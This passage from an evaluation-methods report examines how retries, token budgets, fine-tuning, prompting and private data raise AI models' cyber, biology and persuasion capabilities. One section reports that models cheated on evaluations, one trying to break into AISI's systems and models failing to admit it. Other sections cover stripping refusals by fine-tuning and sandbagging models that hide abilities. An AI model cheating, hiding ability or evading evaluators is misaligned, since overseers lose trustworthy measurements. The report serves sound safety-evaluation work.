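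### How much of the gain came from retrying

An adversary who knew nothing about prompt refinement could have got nearly all of the improvement by rerunning the agent. After ten tries, the agent with refined prompts had failed to solve an average of 6.70 of the 36 tasks, compared with 6.99 for the agent that simply started again. The difference was largest after five tries, at 8.00 against 8.86, which is still less than one task. Refinement also did better when Wei and colleagues gave both methods the same computing budget, even though eight hours allowed at most 15 refined attempts and up to 33 plain ones.

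Wei and colleagues say the agent learned to follow the required output format through refinement, because formatting failures fell from 2.90 tasks to 0.20 over ten tries. But plain retrying reduced them about as much, from 2.38 to 0.10. Refinement may have helped more when the agent was stuck repeating one command. This problem accounted for 0.6 unsolved tasks after ten refined tries and 0.8 after ten plain ones, but these numbers are too small to settle the question.

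Retrying had limits too. If the agent had a 58% chance of solving each task, then by the pass@k formula it would solve 82% of them within two attempts and practically all within ten. The real figures were 68% and 81%. The agent must have had very little chance at some tasks, and more attempts at those would mostly have wasted money.

The other methods helped less. Raising the limit from 10 rounds to 20 and then 30 cut the average number of failures in a single attempt from 18.7 to 16.2 and then 15.1, but going beyond 40 rounds brought no improvement. In one attempt with a limit of 60, the agent produced the same output from the fifth round to the last. Redesigning the workflow twice reduced failures from 16.2 to 13.2, and format errors disappeared. After nine redesigns the average was 13.4, no better than after two.

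Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 33 of its own successful attempts at the practice tasks. They report that five passes through these examples improved its performance on the test tasks. But their count of failures on single attempts was slightly higher after training, at 16.8 after five passes and 16.6 after ten, compared with 16.2 before. The model with ten passes also got stuck on one approach twice as often. The whole procedure took 7.1 of the eight hours, which left little computing time for retries. Thirty-three examples are very few, so this result is weak evidence of what an adversary could gain from training on a larger scale.

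The high school puzzles were also fairly easy. On two harder sets of tasks, the same agent failed an average of 193.5 of 200 tasks and 37.4 of 40 tasks per attempt, and ten extra rounds made almost no difference. A 40% gain on tasks that a model already solves about half the time is not evidence that it would improve similarly on tasks it can hardly do.

### Systems that can and cannot be reset

Adversaries can retry this freely only when a failure uses up nothing but computing time, as when they can restore a private copy of a program after every attempt. A live system keeps the effects of earlier attempts and may, for example, lock an account after several wrong passwords. Wei and colleagues call such environments stateful and assume that an adversary gets only one attempt at them.

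With one attempt, the gain was much smaller. The best result in the paper's failure counts came from the redesigned workflow, which raised the share of tasks solved from 55% to 63% (the unmodified agent's average was slightly higher, at 58%). This eight-point improvement is about a third of what an adversary could gain when retries carried no penalty.

In practice the line is less sharp. Wei and colleagues note that adversaries can study a live target, build a copy and practise on it. A criminal who doesn't care which of a thousand companies pays the ransom gets something close to a fresh start with each one. Propaganda falls on both sides of the line, since a writer can discard any number of drafts in private but cannot take back a post that people have seen.

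### What a larger token budget buys

Adversaries can also let the agent work for longer on each attempt. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied this with the security company Irregular and published the results in March 2026. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, extra tokens made little difference to earlier models, which lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. Models released since November 2025, however, could make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than evaluators usually allowed.

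AISI set a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. A model can process only so much text at once, so the scaffold replaced older parts of the record with summaries. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have reported that the models could not solve these tasks. An average run cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. AISI warns that its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to measure success rates precisely.

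The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, which means that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. If the rate is s₀ at a budget of B₀ tokens, and each doubling adds g points, then the rate at a budget of B tokens is

s(B) = s₀ + g × log₂(B / B₀)

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is an average of about 5.4 points for each of 4.64 doublings. At that rate, the model would reach about 10% at 4 million tokens, 16% at 8 million and 21% at 16 million. Going from 2 million to 4 million takes 2 million extra tokens, while going from 8 million to 16 million takes 8 million for the same gain. To add another 25 points after 50 million, the adversary would need 25 times as many tokens, or 1.25 billion.

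For an evaluator, the important quantity is the ratio between the two budgets. In this example, an adversary who uses ten times as many tokens as the testers gets about 18 points more, whether the testers used 2 million or 20 million. An adversary who uses a hundred times as many gets about 36 points more. The formula cannot hold at every budget, because no success rate exceeds 100%, and nobody can tell from the rising part of the curve where it will flatten.

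AISI's *More compute, more capability* offers a reason for the steady rise. In both cybersecurity and software engineering, the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions and a week's work takes billions. If a test contains tasks of many lengths, each increase in the budget brings longer tasks within reach. A tight limit therefore rules out the longest tasks first, and those are often the ones that matter most to evaluators worried about serious attacks.

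### Two simulated networks

AISI has also built two larger exercises that imitate an attack on a company. One, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reports that no model it tested completed the exercise with a budget below 30 million tokens, so every model would have failed a test that stopped at 10 million.

By May 2026, a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and the other network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports these figures and explains that the networks are small and have no active defenders, and that the agent starts with access to them. The exercises therefore leave out the main difficulty of attacking a live system, which is the risk of being detected.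 They show that the models can plan and carry out a long operation, but not that they could do so against a company that is monitoring its network.

AISI ran these exercises with up to 100 million tokens and expected performance to keep improving beyond that, especially for recent models. The evidence for this is mixed. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) analysed the data from The Last Ones and found that three of the five models were still improving at the limit. The oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off after completing few of the steps, and the newest, Mythos Preview, after completing most of them.

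### Why newer models gain more

Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so evaluators can't correct for a small budget by adding a fixed margin. One recent model's 80% time horizon, the length of task in expert working time at which it succeeds four times out of five, rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. For the best models, AISI estimates an increase from roughly two hours to 14.

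The 14-hour figure is rough, but the evidence that a larger token budget lengthens the horizon is much stronger. The longest task in AISI's set takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more, so the estimate extends a fitted curve past the last data point. AISI said in May that without the limit of 2.5 million tokens, the newest models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon.

McFadyen and colleagues distinguished three ways a newer model can do better. It may solve tasks that older models could not, succeed more consistently at tasks within its reach, or use fewer tokens. On AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks, newer models improved in all three ways, and the gains in reach and consistency were largest on the hardest tasks. The savings in tokens were less regular across the other benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models). Another 10 million tokens can help a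 model that notices its mistakes and recovers from them, but not one that keeps repeating the same failed steps.

A fixed token budget can therefore understate progress. AISI found that the time horizons of the best models grew about 60% faster over the past year when measured at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If evaluators keep the same limit from year to year, their results are easier to compare but probably fall further below what the models can do.

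McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short attempts that shared the same total budget, and found that the advantage of ten attempts shrank with newer models on all five benchmarks they checked. On a set of mathematics problems, the three newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. Wei and colleagues' result, in which most of the gain came from retrying, used an older and smaller model. An adversary with a 2026 model may gain more from one long attempt than from many short ones. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

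### Where more tokens gained little

McFadyen and colleagues tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, giving the models large budgets and letting them submit answers repeatedly. The table compares their results with those at the largest budget commonly used for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
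| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to existing software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two programming benchmarks were small partly because their usual budgets are already large and the test less than doubled them. AISI reports an increase of about 25% on the same two benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath average should also be interpreted cautiously, because it is based on only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

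HealthBench is a better example of extra effort that gained little, because the score barely moved when the budget rose more than 600-fold. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. Much of what a propagandist or fraudster wants from a model is probably closer to a medical conversation than to a program in how easily the agent can check it.

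Choosing among several answers helped on HealthBench. When McFadyen and colleagues counted any above-median score as a success, one long attempt succeeded 50% of the time, while at least one of ten shorter attempts succeeded 78% of the time. But the researchers used the benchmark's scoring guide, written by doctors, to credit each attempt with its best submission. On their own, the models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. An adversary without a scoring guide would benefit less, unless a person or another model could judge the answers well.

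The clearest negative result in cybersecurity comes from *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study by an international network of government AI institutes. The network tested two open-weight models, identified only as Model E and Model F, on the InterCode puzzles and on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level tasks. The testers gave each model ten attempts per task and changed one setting at a time.

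Doubling Model E's budget on Cybench from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no further successes, even though the model had used up the whole smaller budget in 81% of its failed attempts. Under the pattern in AISI's example, one doubling would have added about five points. Judging by the records of the attempts, the extra tokens mostly gave Model E longer to repeat itself. In 55% of all its attempts, it at some point restated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next. Model F rarely used up its budget because it often gave up first. Both models had passed the point of diminishing returns before 1 million tokens.

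Changing the prompts did not help either. Model E's score on InterCode fell from 67.5% to about 62% with each of two prompts that asked for more explicit reasoning. In the overall statistical analysis, neither changing prompts nor removing individual tools had a significant effect. When the testers removed the tool for running Python programs, the agents ran Python through the command line instead.

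These results fit with AISI's if Models E and F resemble the older models that could not use a large budget. Seah and colleagues say that more capable models might gain from a higher limit. They also found signs that retrying would have helped. Model F solved 45 of the 79 InterCode tasks in some attempts but not in others, and Model E did the same with 39. Some failures came from faults in the test environment, which make scores too low whatever the token budget. A search of the records found signs of such faults in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. One task gave the wrong name for a file, which directly caused four failures in ten attempts.

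Even with a strong model, the effect of spending more depends on the task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) calculates how many completed runs would have succeeded under a smaller budget. On Cybench, more money and tokens brought more successes, though the size of the effect varied widely. On a benchmark of defensive security work, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a lower cost than some other models, and extra spending brought no meaningful improvement.

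### When a model cheats

Long runs also give a model more opportunities to get the right answer without solving the problem. It might find a published solution on the internet or extract the answer from the software that runs the test. The automatic check still records a success, so the measured success rate is too high.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined for cheating tried it at least some of the time. In one case, the testers had set up a task incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. Asking models afterwards did not reliably detect cheating, because they did not consistently admit to it.

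AISI says that its staff read the records of its published capability evaluations by hand and that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated the results. Cheating is therefore unlikely to explain why performance rises with token budgets, though staff may have missed some cases. However, cheating significantly affected a test of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do.

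A real intruder has no rules to follow, so an agent that cheats by looking for unexpected routes into a system could be more useful to them. But looking up the solution to a published exercise would not help against a company whose weaknesses nobody has published. To judge how far cheating inflates a score, evaluators need to know which kind took place.

### Skill, money and patience

CSET expected adversaries to have greater technical capabilities as well as greater resources, and these experiments mostly measure the effect of resources. Raising a token limit takes money but no special skill, and McFadyen and colleagues summarised long records with a standard method included in AISI's free testing software. Retrying takes only patience. Even prompt refinement relied on computing time rather than the operator's skill in Wei and colleagues' experiment, because the model wrote its own notes.

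Almost anyone can afford $36 of processor time or a $10 run, so a test with a tight token limit may understate what both ordinary users and dedicated adversaries can do. Testers and adversaries differ more often in how they spread their money than in how much they can spend. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks cost about $3,550 per model. An adversary with a single target could spend the same amount on 355 attempts at it.

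There is much less evidence on skill. The joint testing exercise varied the prompts, but it used only two general-purpose variants, and Seah and colleagues say there was no time for more. Nobody studied the failures and rewrote the prompts in response, as an expert would. Wei and colleagues point out that real adversaries could do this by hand, or add tools such as a web browser, but did not test either. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold throughout, so they call their results a conservative lower bound.

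A skilled operator might therefore do considerably better than any of these experiments suggest, as the Google researchers did with GPT-4 Turbo. But newer models may leave less for an expert to add, since even the two models in the joint exercise worked around a missing tool without help. None of these studies compared novices with experts on the same model and tasks, so it is still unclear how much an expert adds.

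## Experiments that train the model further

Prompts, tools and larger token budgets don't change a model's weights, but an adversary with an open-weight model can also fine-tune it. Wei and colleagues tried fine-tuning on 33 examples and gained little, but a state could afford far more training. OpenAI has tried to measure what training on that scale could achieve. Other researchers hid some of a model's abilities and then measured how much of them training recovered.

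### What fine-tuning can change

Fine-tuning can raise a model's score on a harmful task by stopping it from refusing, by bringing out ability it has but does not normally show, or by adding knowledge from data the developer never used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, similarly lists undoing a model's safety training separately from optimising its performance for harmful uses.

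Suppose a model refuses half of a set of harmful tasks and solves 40% of the rest, for a score of 20%. If the tasks it refuses are no harder than the others, training that ends the refusals raises the score to 40%. Further training on worked examples might raise it to 50%, and training on an adversary's private records might raise it to 65%. Testers who tried only the released model would underestimate this adversary's score by 45 points, while those who ended the refusals and trained on worked examples would underestimate it by 15.

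Testers who have the model's parameters can measure much of this understatement without knowing who the adversary is. They can count refusals before and after further training. They can also train the model on a handful of correct answers. If its score jumps, the model probably had most of the ability already, because a handful of answers contains too little information to teach that ability.

Outside evaluators find it much harder to test how much a model would gain from training on new knowledge, because the gain depends on the adversary's data as well as on the model. They do not have the notebooks of a secret weapons programme, and they cannot easily make a substitute without knowing what the notebooks contain. A substitute built from public sources may contain little that the model has not already seen, so training on the real records might succeed even if training on the substitute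 fails.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues fine-tuned the larger of its two versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They kept the resulting models private.

They assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This adversary cannot train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the model took 2.1 million processor-hours. At about $4.50 an hour, the price in Wei and colleagues' experiment, $1 million would buy about a tenth of those hours.

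The main method was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Wallace and colleagues used the system that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models, and few adversaries have anything comparable, so a lack of technical skill is unlikely to have lowered the results much.

One round of training cut gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% without harming its general ability. For biology, OpenAI then trained the model to search the web and gave it several specialised datasets. These included public sets of biology questions, OpenAI's own questions on practical laboratory knowledge, and laboratory protocols from the internet into which o3, another OpenAI model, had inserted errors for gpt-oss to find.

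Biology scores rose substantially on many tests. The table compares the fine-tuned model with human experts, using scores from Wallace and colleagues and OpenAI's model card. A "strong expert" is at the 80th percentile of the experts.

| Biology test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about creating biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
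| Correcting errors in published protocols | 42% for the median expert | Below the median |
| Correcting errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below a strong expert |

OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as High if it could give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. It had judged o3 to be below this level, so o3 was the main point of comparison. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on the multiple-choice questions and did worse on the other three tests. In the model card, however, o3 leads on the multiple-choice questions too. On further tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two models performed about equally on average.

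Being slightly worse than o3 is not very reassuring, because o3 was close to the High level. METR (2025), which reviewed the study's methods, notes that o3 had already passed the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. METR also points out that OpenAI has not published the scores that would count as High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not share them, so outsiders can't check how close the model came to High.

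For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and tested it on held-out professional-level ones. Its score rose by less than the margin of error and ended three points below o3's. They also tested the model on five simulated networks that required a chain of steps. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of them unaided.

### Why biology improved and cybersecurity did not

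Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from better use of the web. The released model scored zero on the long written questions because it refused to answer them. Testers using a version without refusals and with a browser would probably have found most of the gain without specialised biology training.

Neither change helped in cybersecurity. Removing refusals made no difference because the released model never refused the cybersecurity tasks. Even after training with a browser, the model did not try to use it in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, misunderstanding time limits, using tools poorly and dropping promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on work of this kind, so a few hundred more puzzles added little.

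Wallace and colleagues tried other ways to raise the cybersecurity scores. They trained the model on successful attempts by a stronger OpenAI model, and they had it propose several next steps at each point and choose the best. None of these methods added more than four percentage points. In biology, letting several copies of the model vote on each answer did not help either.

They also estimated how many attempts gpt-oss would need to solve 75% of the professional challenges, and arrived at 367. The usual pass@k formula assumes that attempts are independent, so they fitted a version that allows for repeated mistakes:

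pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

If α is 1, this is the usual formula, and if α is smaller, each extra attempt counts for less than the one before. If p were 20%, for example, a 75% success rate after 367 attempts would mean that α is about 0.31 and that the 367 attempts are equivalent to only about six independent ones. Reaching a 90% success rate would take about 1,900 attempts.

Wallace and colleagues call their estimate of 367 attempts naive. Elsewhere they write that reaching 50% would take hundreds of attempts, so the figure is better treated as a rough order of magnitude. It is also too low if any of the challenges is impossible for the model. They think a well-resourced group could make this many attempts in private, for example when searching open-source code for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

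### How the study may have missed the maximum

OpenAI's model card says the results on the professional challenges "likely represent lower bounds on model capability", which is an odd description for a worst-case study. Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why they may have fallen short:

- Their training sets were fairly small and had gaps. They had plenty of cryptography puzzles, for example, but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software.
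- Their scaffolds were simple. Other researchers have improved results by having a model delegate parts of a task to further agents, and specialised security software or combinations of several models might also help.
- Many harmful capabilities depend on knowledge more than on reasoning. Training on large amounts of additional text, including the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out, might add more than reinforcement learning did.

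Time also limited the review, because METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations and judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six most urgent ones. Across all its outside reviewers, OpenAI received 22 recommendations and acted on 11. It declined to apply a stronger scaffold to every test because it expected little further gain. That may well be right, since the scaffold added little where OpenAI tried it, but OpenAI did not measure the gain on the other tests.

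Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models, but did not fine-tune DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking. They acknowledge that they therefore underestimated the worst those models could do. This probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to the danger from models already available. The study also does not measure the total danger from open models in 2025, which is what matters to an adversary who can choose among them.

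### Models with deliberately hidden abilities

Nobody knows the upper limit of gpt-oss's abilities, so Wallace and colleagues could not check how close their training came to it. Researchers can avoid this problem by hiding an ability whose level they know and then trying to recover it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) did this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise, then tried to restore the good answers without the password.

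On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, training on a single correct example often recovered most of the model's ability, and 512 examples worked little better than four. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Training on one subject also restored the model's ability in other locked subjects, even when each subject had its own password.

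Results depended heavily on the quality of the examples. When these came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models outperformed Llama but often stayed far below their known ability, however many examples the researchers used. Evaluators who train a strong model on a weaker one's answers can therefore underestimate the strong model. Greenblatt and colleagues raise this concern about Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier version of Claude.

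The experiments also included reinforcement learning, which needs no examples but does need a way to recognise correct answers. It recovered most of the ability to write programs and to explain mistakes in them, but did much worse on mathematics. Without the password, the mathematics model imitated a weak model and seldom produced a correct solution, so training had few successes to reinforce. Anyone trying to train gpt-oss on OpenAI's simulated networks would face a similar obstacle, because the model never completed one unaided.

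These locked models were not a fair test of prompting, because Greenblatt and colleagues had made no effort to make them resist clever prompts. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) compares the methods more directly and adds a new type of locked model that is harder to unlock. Prompting recovered the hidden ability of both the old and new types on multiple-choice questions. When the task was to write programs, only fine-tuning worked on the new type. Activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs, failed even on the multiple-choice questions.

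In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their ability. A second team had 160 person-hours to find those two using prompts, records of the models' answers and measurements of their internal signals. It classified only one of the five models correctly. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

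Training on one correct example of the task nevertheless restored full performance in both models that had hidden their ability. The team still struggled to identify these models because honest models sometimes improved as well. This difficulty matters when testers want to catch a model that hides its ability, but much less when they want to find out what an adversary could get from it, because they then need the highest score whatever the reason for the improvement.

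The training example had to come from a task on which the model was hiding its ability. Taylor and colleagues found that training on other tasks did not restore the hidden abilities, and Greenblatt and colleagues gained little from training on subjects in which they had never locked the model's ability. For some dangerous tasks, evaluators may be unable to obtain even one correct example, while an experienced adversary may have many.

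Abilities that only further training can recover matter most for open-weight and stolen models, which an adversary can fine-tune freely. AISI has found that tests based on retraining tend to overestimate how vulnerable a model is to other attacks.

### Whether ordinary models have similar hidden abilities

Researchers know of only a few cases in which ordinary models had an ability that standard prompts failed to bring out. Greenblatt and colleagues mention one in which some models gave worse answers to users who described themselves as uneducated. They built artificial cases because real ones are too rare to study systematically.

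The researchers who trained the password-locked models list several reasons why real hidden abilities may be harder to recover than the ones they locked. A locked model can follow a simple rule about whether the password is present, while an ordinary model's performance may depend on its prompt in more complicated ways. The researchers had also trained most of their models to do the task well before locking them, which may have made the ability easier to recover. And an ordinary model might never produce a good answer by chance, which would leave reinforcement learning with nothing to reward.

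One experiment suggests that an ability is moderately easier to recover if the model learned it before being locked. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models on an artificial task with the lock in place from the start. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many examples as unlocking models that had learned the task before being locked. The number of examples was still small, although the models were also very small, with only 18 million parameters.

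Some of the honest models' improvement in Taylor and colleagues' contest may have been recovery from earlier damage, which weakens it as evidence even though nobody had trained these models to hide anything. The opposing team had given them odd habits, such as using double negatives, and the rules allowed their scores to fall by up to five points in the process.

The gpt-oss study used an ordinary model, and its results differ greatly from those on locked models. Training on a stronger model's successful attempts should have brought out any cybersecurity ability that was easy to elicit, but the gain was at most four points. Most likely, gpt-oss had little such ability left to find. OpenAI had already given it extensive reinforcement learning, which brings out much of what a model can do. Models with less of this training may have more left to recover.

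Experiments on locked models show that fine-tuning is good at finding hidden abilities when correct examples are available. They can't show how often ordinary models have hidden abilities, because the researchers chose how much to hide.

### Newer open-weight models

Open-weight models have improved since gpt-oss. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a 2026 evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. SaferAI found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses.

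An adversary would gain nothing by removing refusals from a model that does not refuse, so testing GLM-5.2 as released should miss less than testing gpt-oss as released, at least on tasks like SaferAI's. The small gains in the gpt-oss study are weak evidence of how much specialised training would add to GLM-5.2. Training could add more to a model that sometimes completes a long attack, because reinforcement learning can build on those successes, and gpt-oss had none on the simulated networks. But the developer of a newer model may already have trained it heavily on similar work, leaving less for an adversary to gain.

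Wallace and colleagues did not expect their result to hold for long. They warned that if capabilities kept improving at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might reach the High level. They added that a series of releases could reach it gradually, each model only slightly more dangerous than the last.

### Data that only the adversary has

The gpt-oss study contains one indirect test of how much difference additional data makes. OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half when it trained gpt-oss, but not when it trained o4-mini, a model of similar general ability. Wallace and colleagues trained both models to stop refusing, and the two then did about equally well on biology tests. The researchers suggest that an adversary might not quickly gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology text.

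This comparison is weak evidence about private data. The two models differ in other ways that could have hidden an effect. Halving a large dataset may also remove little knowledge if the same facts appear in many documents, whereas a company's unpublished results may appear nowhere else.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* examines models trained on biological sequences instead of ordinary language. Their developers had left some hazardous data out of the training set, but fine-tuning could quickly restore the missing knowledge in some cases. There were also signs that the models already contained some of the relevant information. Part of the improvement may have come from drawing out that information, so it is hard to say how much the models learned from the new data.

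The biology tests on which gpt-oss fell short may indicate where private data could help most. For one of them, scientists wrote out 52 laboratory procedures from their own work that nobody could find online, then added errors for the model to correct. Correcting these errors requires the kind of practical knowledge that laboratories keep in their own records. Wallace and colleagues tried to train the model in this skill, but they used protocols from the internet and errors invented by o3. This data probably contained little practical knowledge that was new to OpenAI's models, so the remaining weakness does not show how the model would perform after training on a laboratory's own records.

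One reason to expect less from such data is that an organisation with years of specialised records usually employs the people who wrote them, and those people may need the model's help least. The danger is greater if the knowledge reaches somebody who lacks both the records and the staff. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own work and then publishes the new model. Anyone who downloaded the model could benefit from the company's data without seeing that data. OpenAI's assumptions about the adversary excluded this case, and METR says OpenAI did not ask it to assess the risk.

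## Later persuasion experiments and the tasks the GPT-3 study left out

Researchers have to test whether a text persuades on people, whereas a program can check whether an agent has broken into a computer. They give the text to one group, keep it from another, and compare the two groups' opinions. CSET did this for one of its six tasks, and other researchers have since run much larger experiments. Newer models write better than GPT-3 did, so a larger effect in 2026 does not by itself show that CSET underestimated GPT-3. The most useful comparisons keep the model the same and change how people use it.

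### GPT-3 against real propaganda

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, tested GPT-3 itself, so their experiment is the closest check on CSET's claim. They collected six articles of 151 to 308 words that journalists or researchers had exposed as part of covert campaigns from Iran or Russia. For each article, they gave GPT-3 one or two sentences containing its main point, along with three complete propaganda articles on other topics. GPT-3 wrote three articles per topic, and the researchers rejected drafts only for being too short or too long.

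In December 2021, 8,221 American adults each read articles on two of the six topics and said whether they agreed with the main claim of every topic. Their answers on the four topics they hadn't read about served as the comparison.

| What people had read on the topic | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| GPT-3's articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, minus two that missed the point | 45.6% |
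| GPT-3's articles from edited prompts | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| The best of three GPT-3 articles from edited prompts | 52.7% |

The researchers edited the prompts by stating the main claim in plain English and correcting the language of the example articles. Editing and selection together raised GPT-3's effect from 19.1 to 28.3 points above the comparison group, with no change to the model. Some of this gain is luck, because the researchers used the same survey results to pick the best article on each topic and to measure its effect. If every article had about the same number of readers, luck would account for at most about two of the 6.3 points that selection added.

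Buchanan had doubted that GPT-3 could reliably write persuasive articles much longer than a tweet. Given three full examples instead of a headline, GPT-3 wrote articles of about 200 words that were nearly as persuasive as those of professional propagandists. CSET's team therefore probably underestimated its ability to write short articles, and the fuller prompts are a likely reason for the difference. Matching the professionals was not a demanding test, though. Only 38.7% of readers found the original propaganda trustworthy, and many probably had no firm opinion beforehand on claims such as whether Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the American border wall.

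Goldstein and colleagues thought their estimates might be a lower bound, because better models had since appeared and because a real campaign could show people many articles instead of one. The first reason concerns the danger from later models, not how well anyone had tested GPT-3. The second could apply to GPT-3 too, but they did not test whether showing people more articles persuades more of them.

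### What better prompts and private data add

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, directly measured the effects of prompting and specialised training. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults took part in three experiments with 19 models and 707 political positions. They rated their agreement with a position on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for two to ten turns, and rated it again. The researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

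| Change | Effect before the change (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing in the model's original training | 10.6 | 1.59 |
| A prompt that asks for facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.29 |
| Specialised training to pick the most persuasive reply, open-weight models | 7.3 | 2.32 |
| The same method, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.63 |
| Personal information about the listener | 8.5 | 0.43 |

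The basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Adding a few sentences that asked for facts and evidence made the model 27% more persuasive. Two well-known strategies did worse than the basic prompt: moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, a long sympathetic conversation about the listener's experiences.

An evaluator who relied on research into human persuaders might therefore choose a prompt that makes the model less persuasive. This may have happened in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), which reports two experiments with 10,417 American participants. The researchers based their prompts on canvasser training materials and told Claude to listen, show compassion and build rapport. The chatbot persuaded people about as well as a video of a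 human advocate did. It typically wrote fewer than 300 words per conversation, so it cannot have supplied many facts. The country, issues and models also differed from those in the British experiments, so the prompt is only one possible explanation.

The specialised training is the closest example in this research of what an adversary could do with private data. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o to predict how persuasive a reply would be, using records of 56,283 conversations and of how much each had changed the listener's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

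Having a system choose among a model's replies raised the persuasive effect of open-weight models by about a third, but that of commercial models by only 6%. Commercial models may give more uniform replies, leaving the system less to choose from. The method raised the effect of a small Llama model, which can run on a laptop, from about six points to nine, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Private data may therefore help an adversary with a cheap model more than one with the best model available.

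The researchers also used their records in a simpler way, by fine-tuning open-weight models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. The gain was 0.26 points, which could be due to chance. An adversary with the same records could easily have tried only this method and concluded that the records were worthless. But the researchers think a better version of the selection method would gain more, because theirs chose only among replies to the same prompt.

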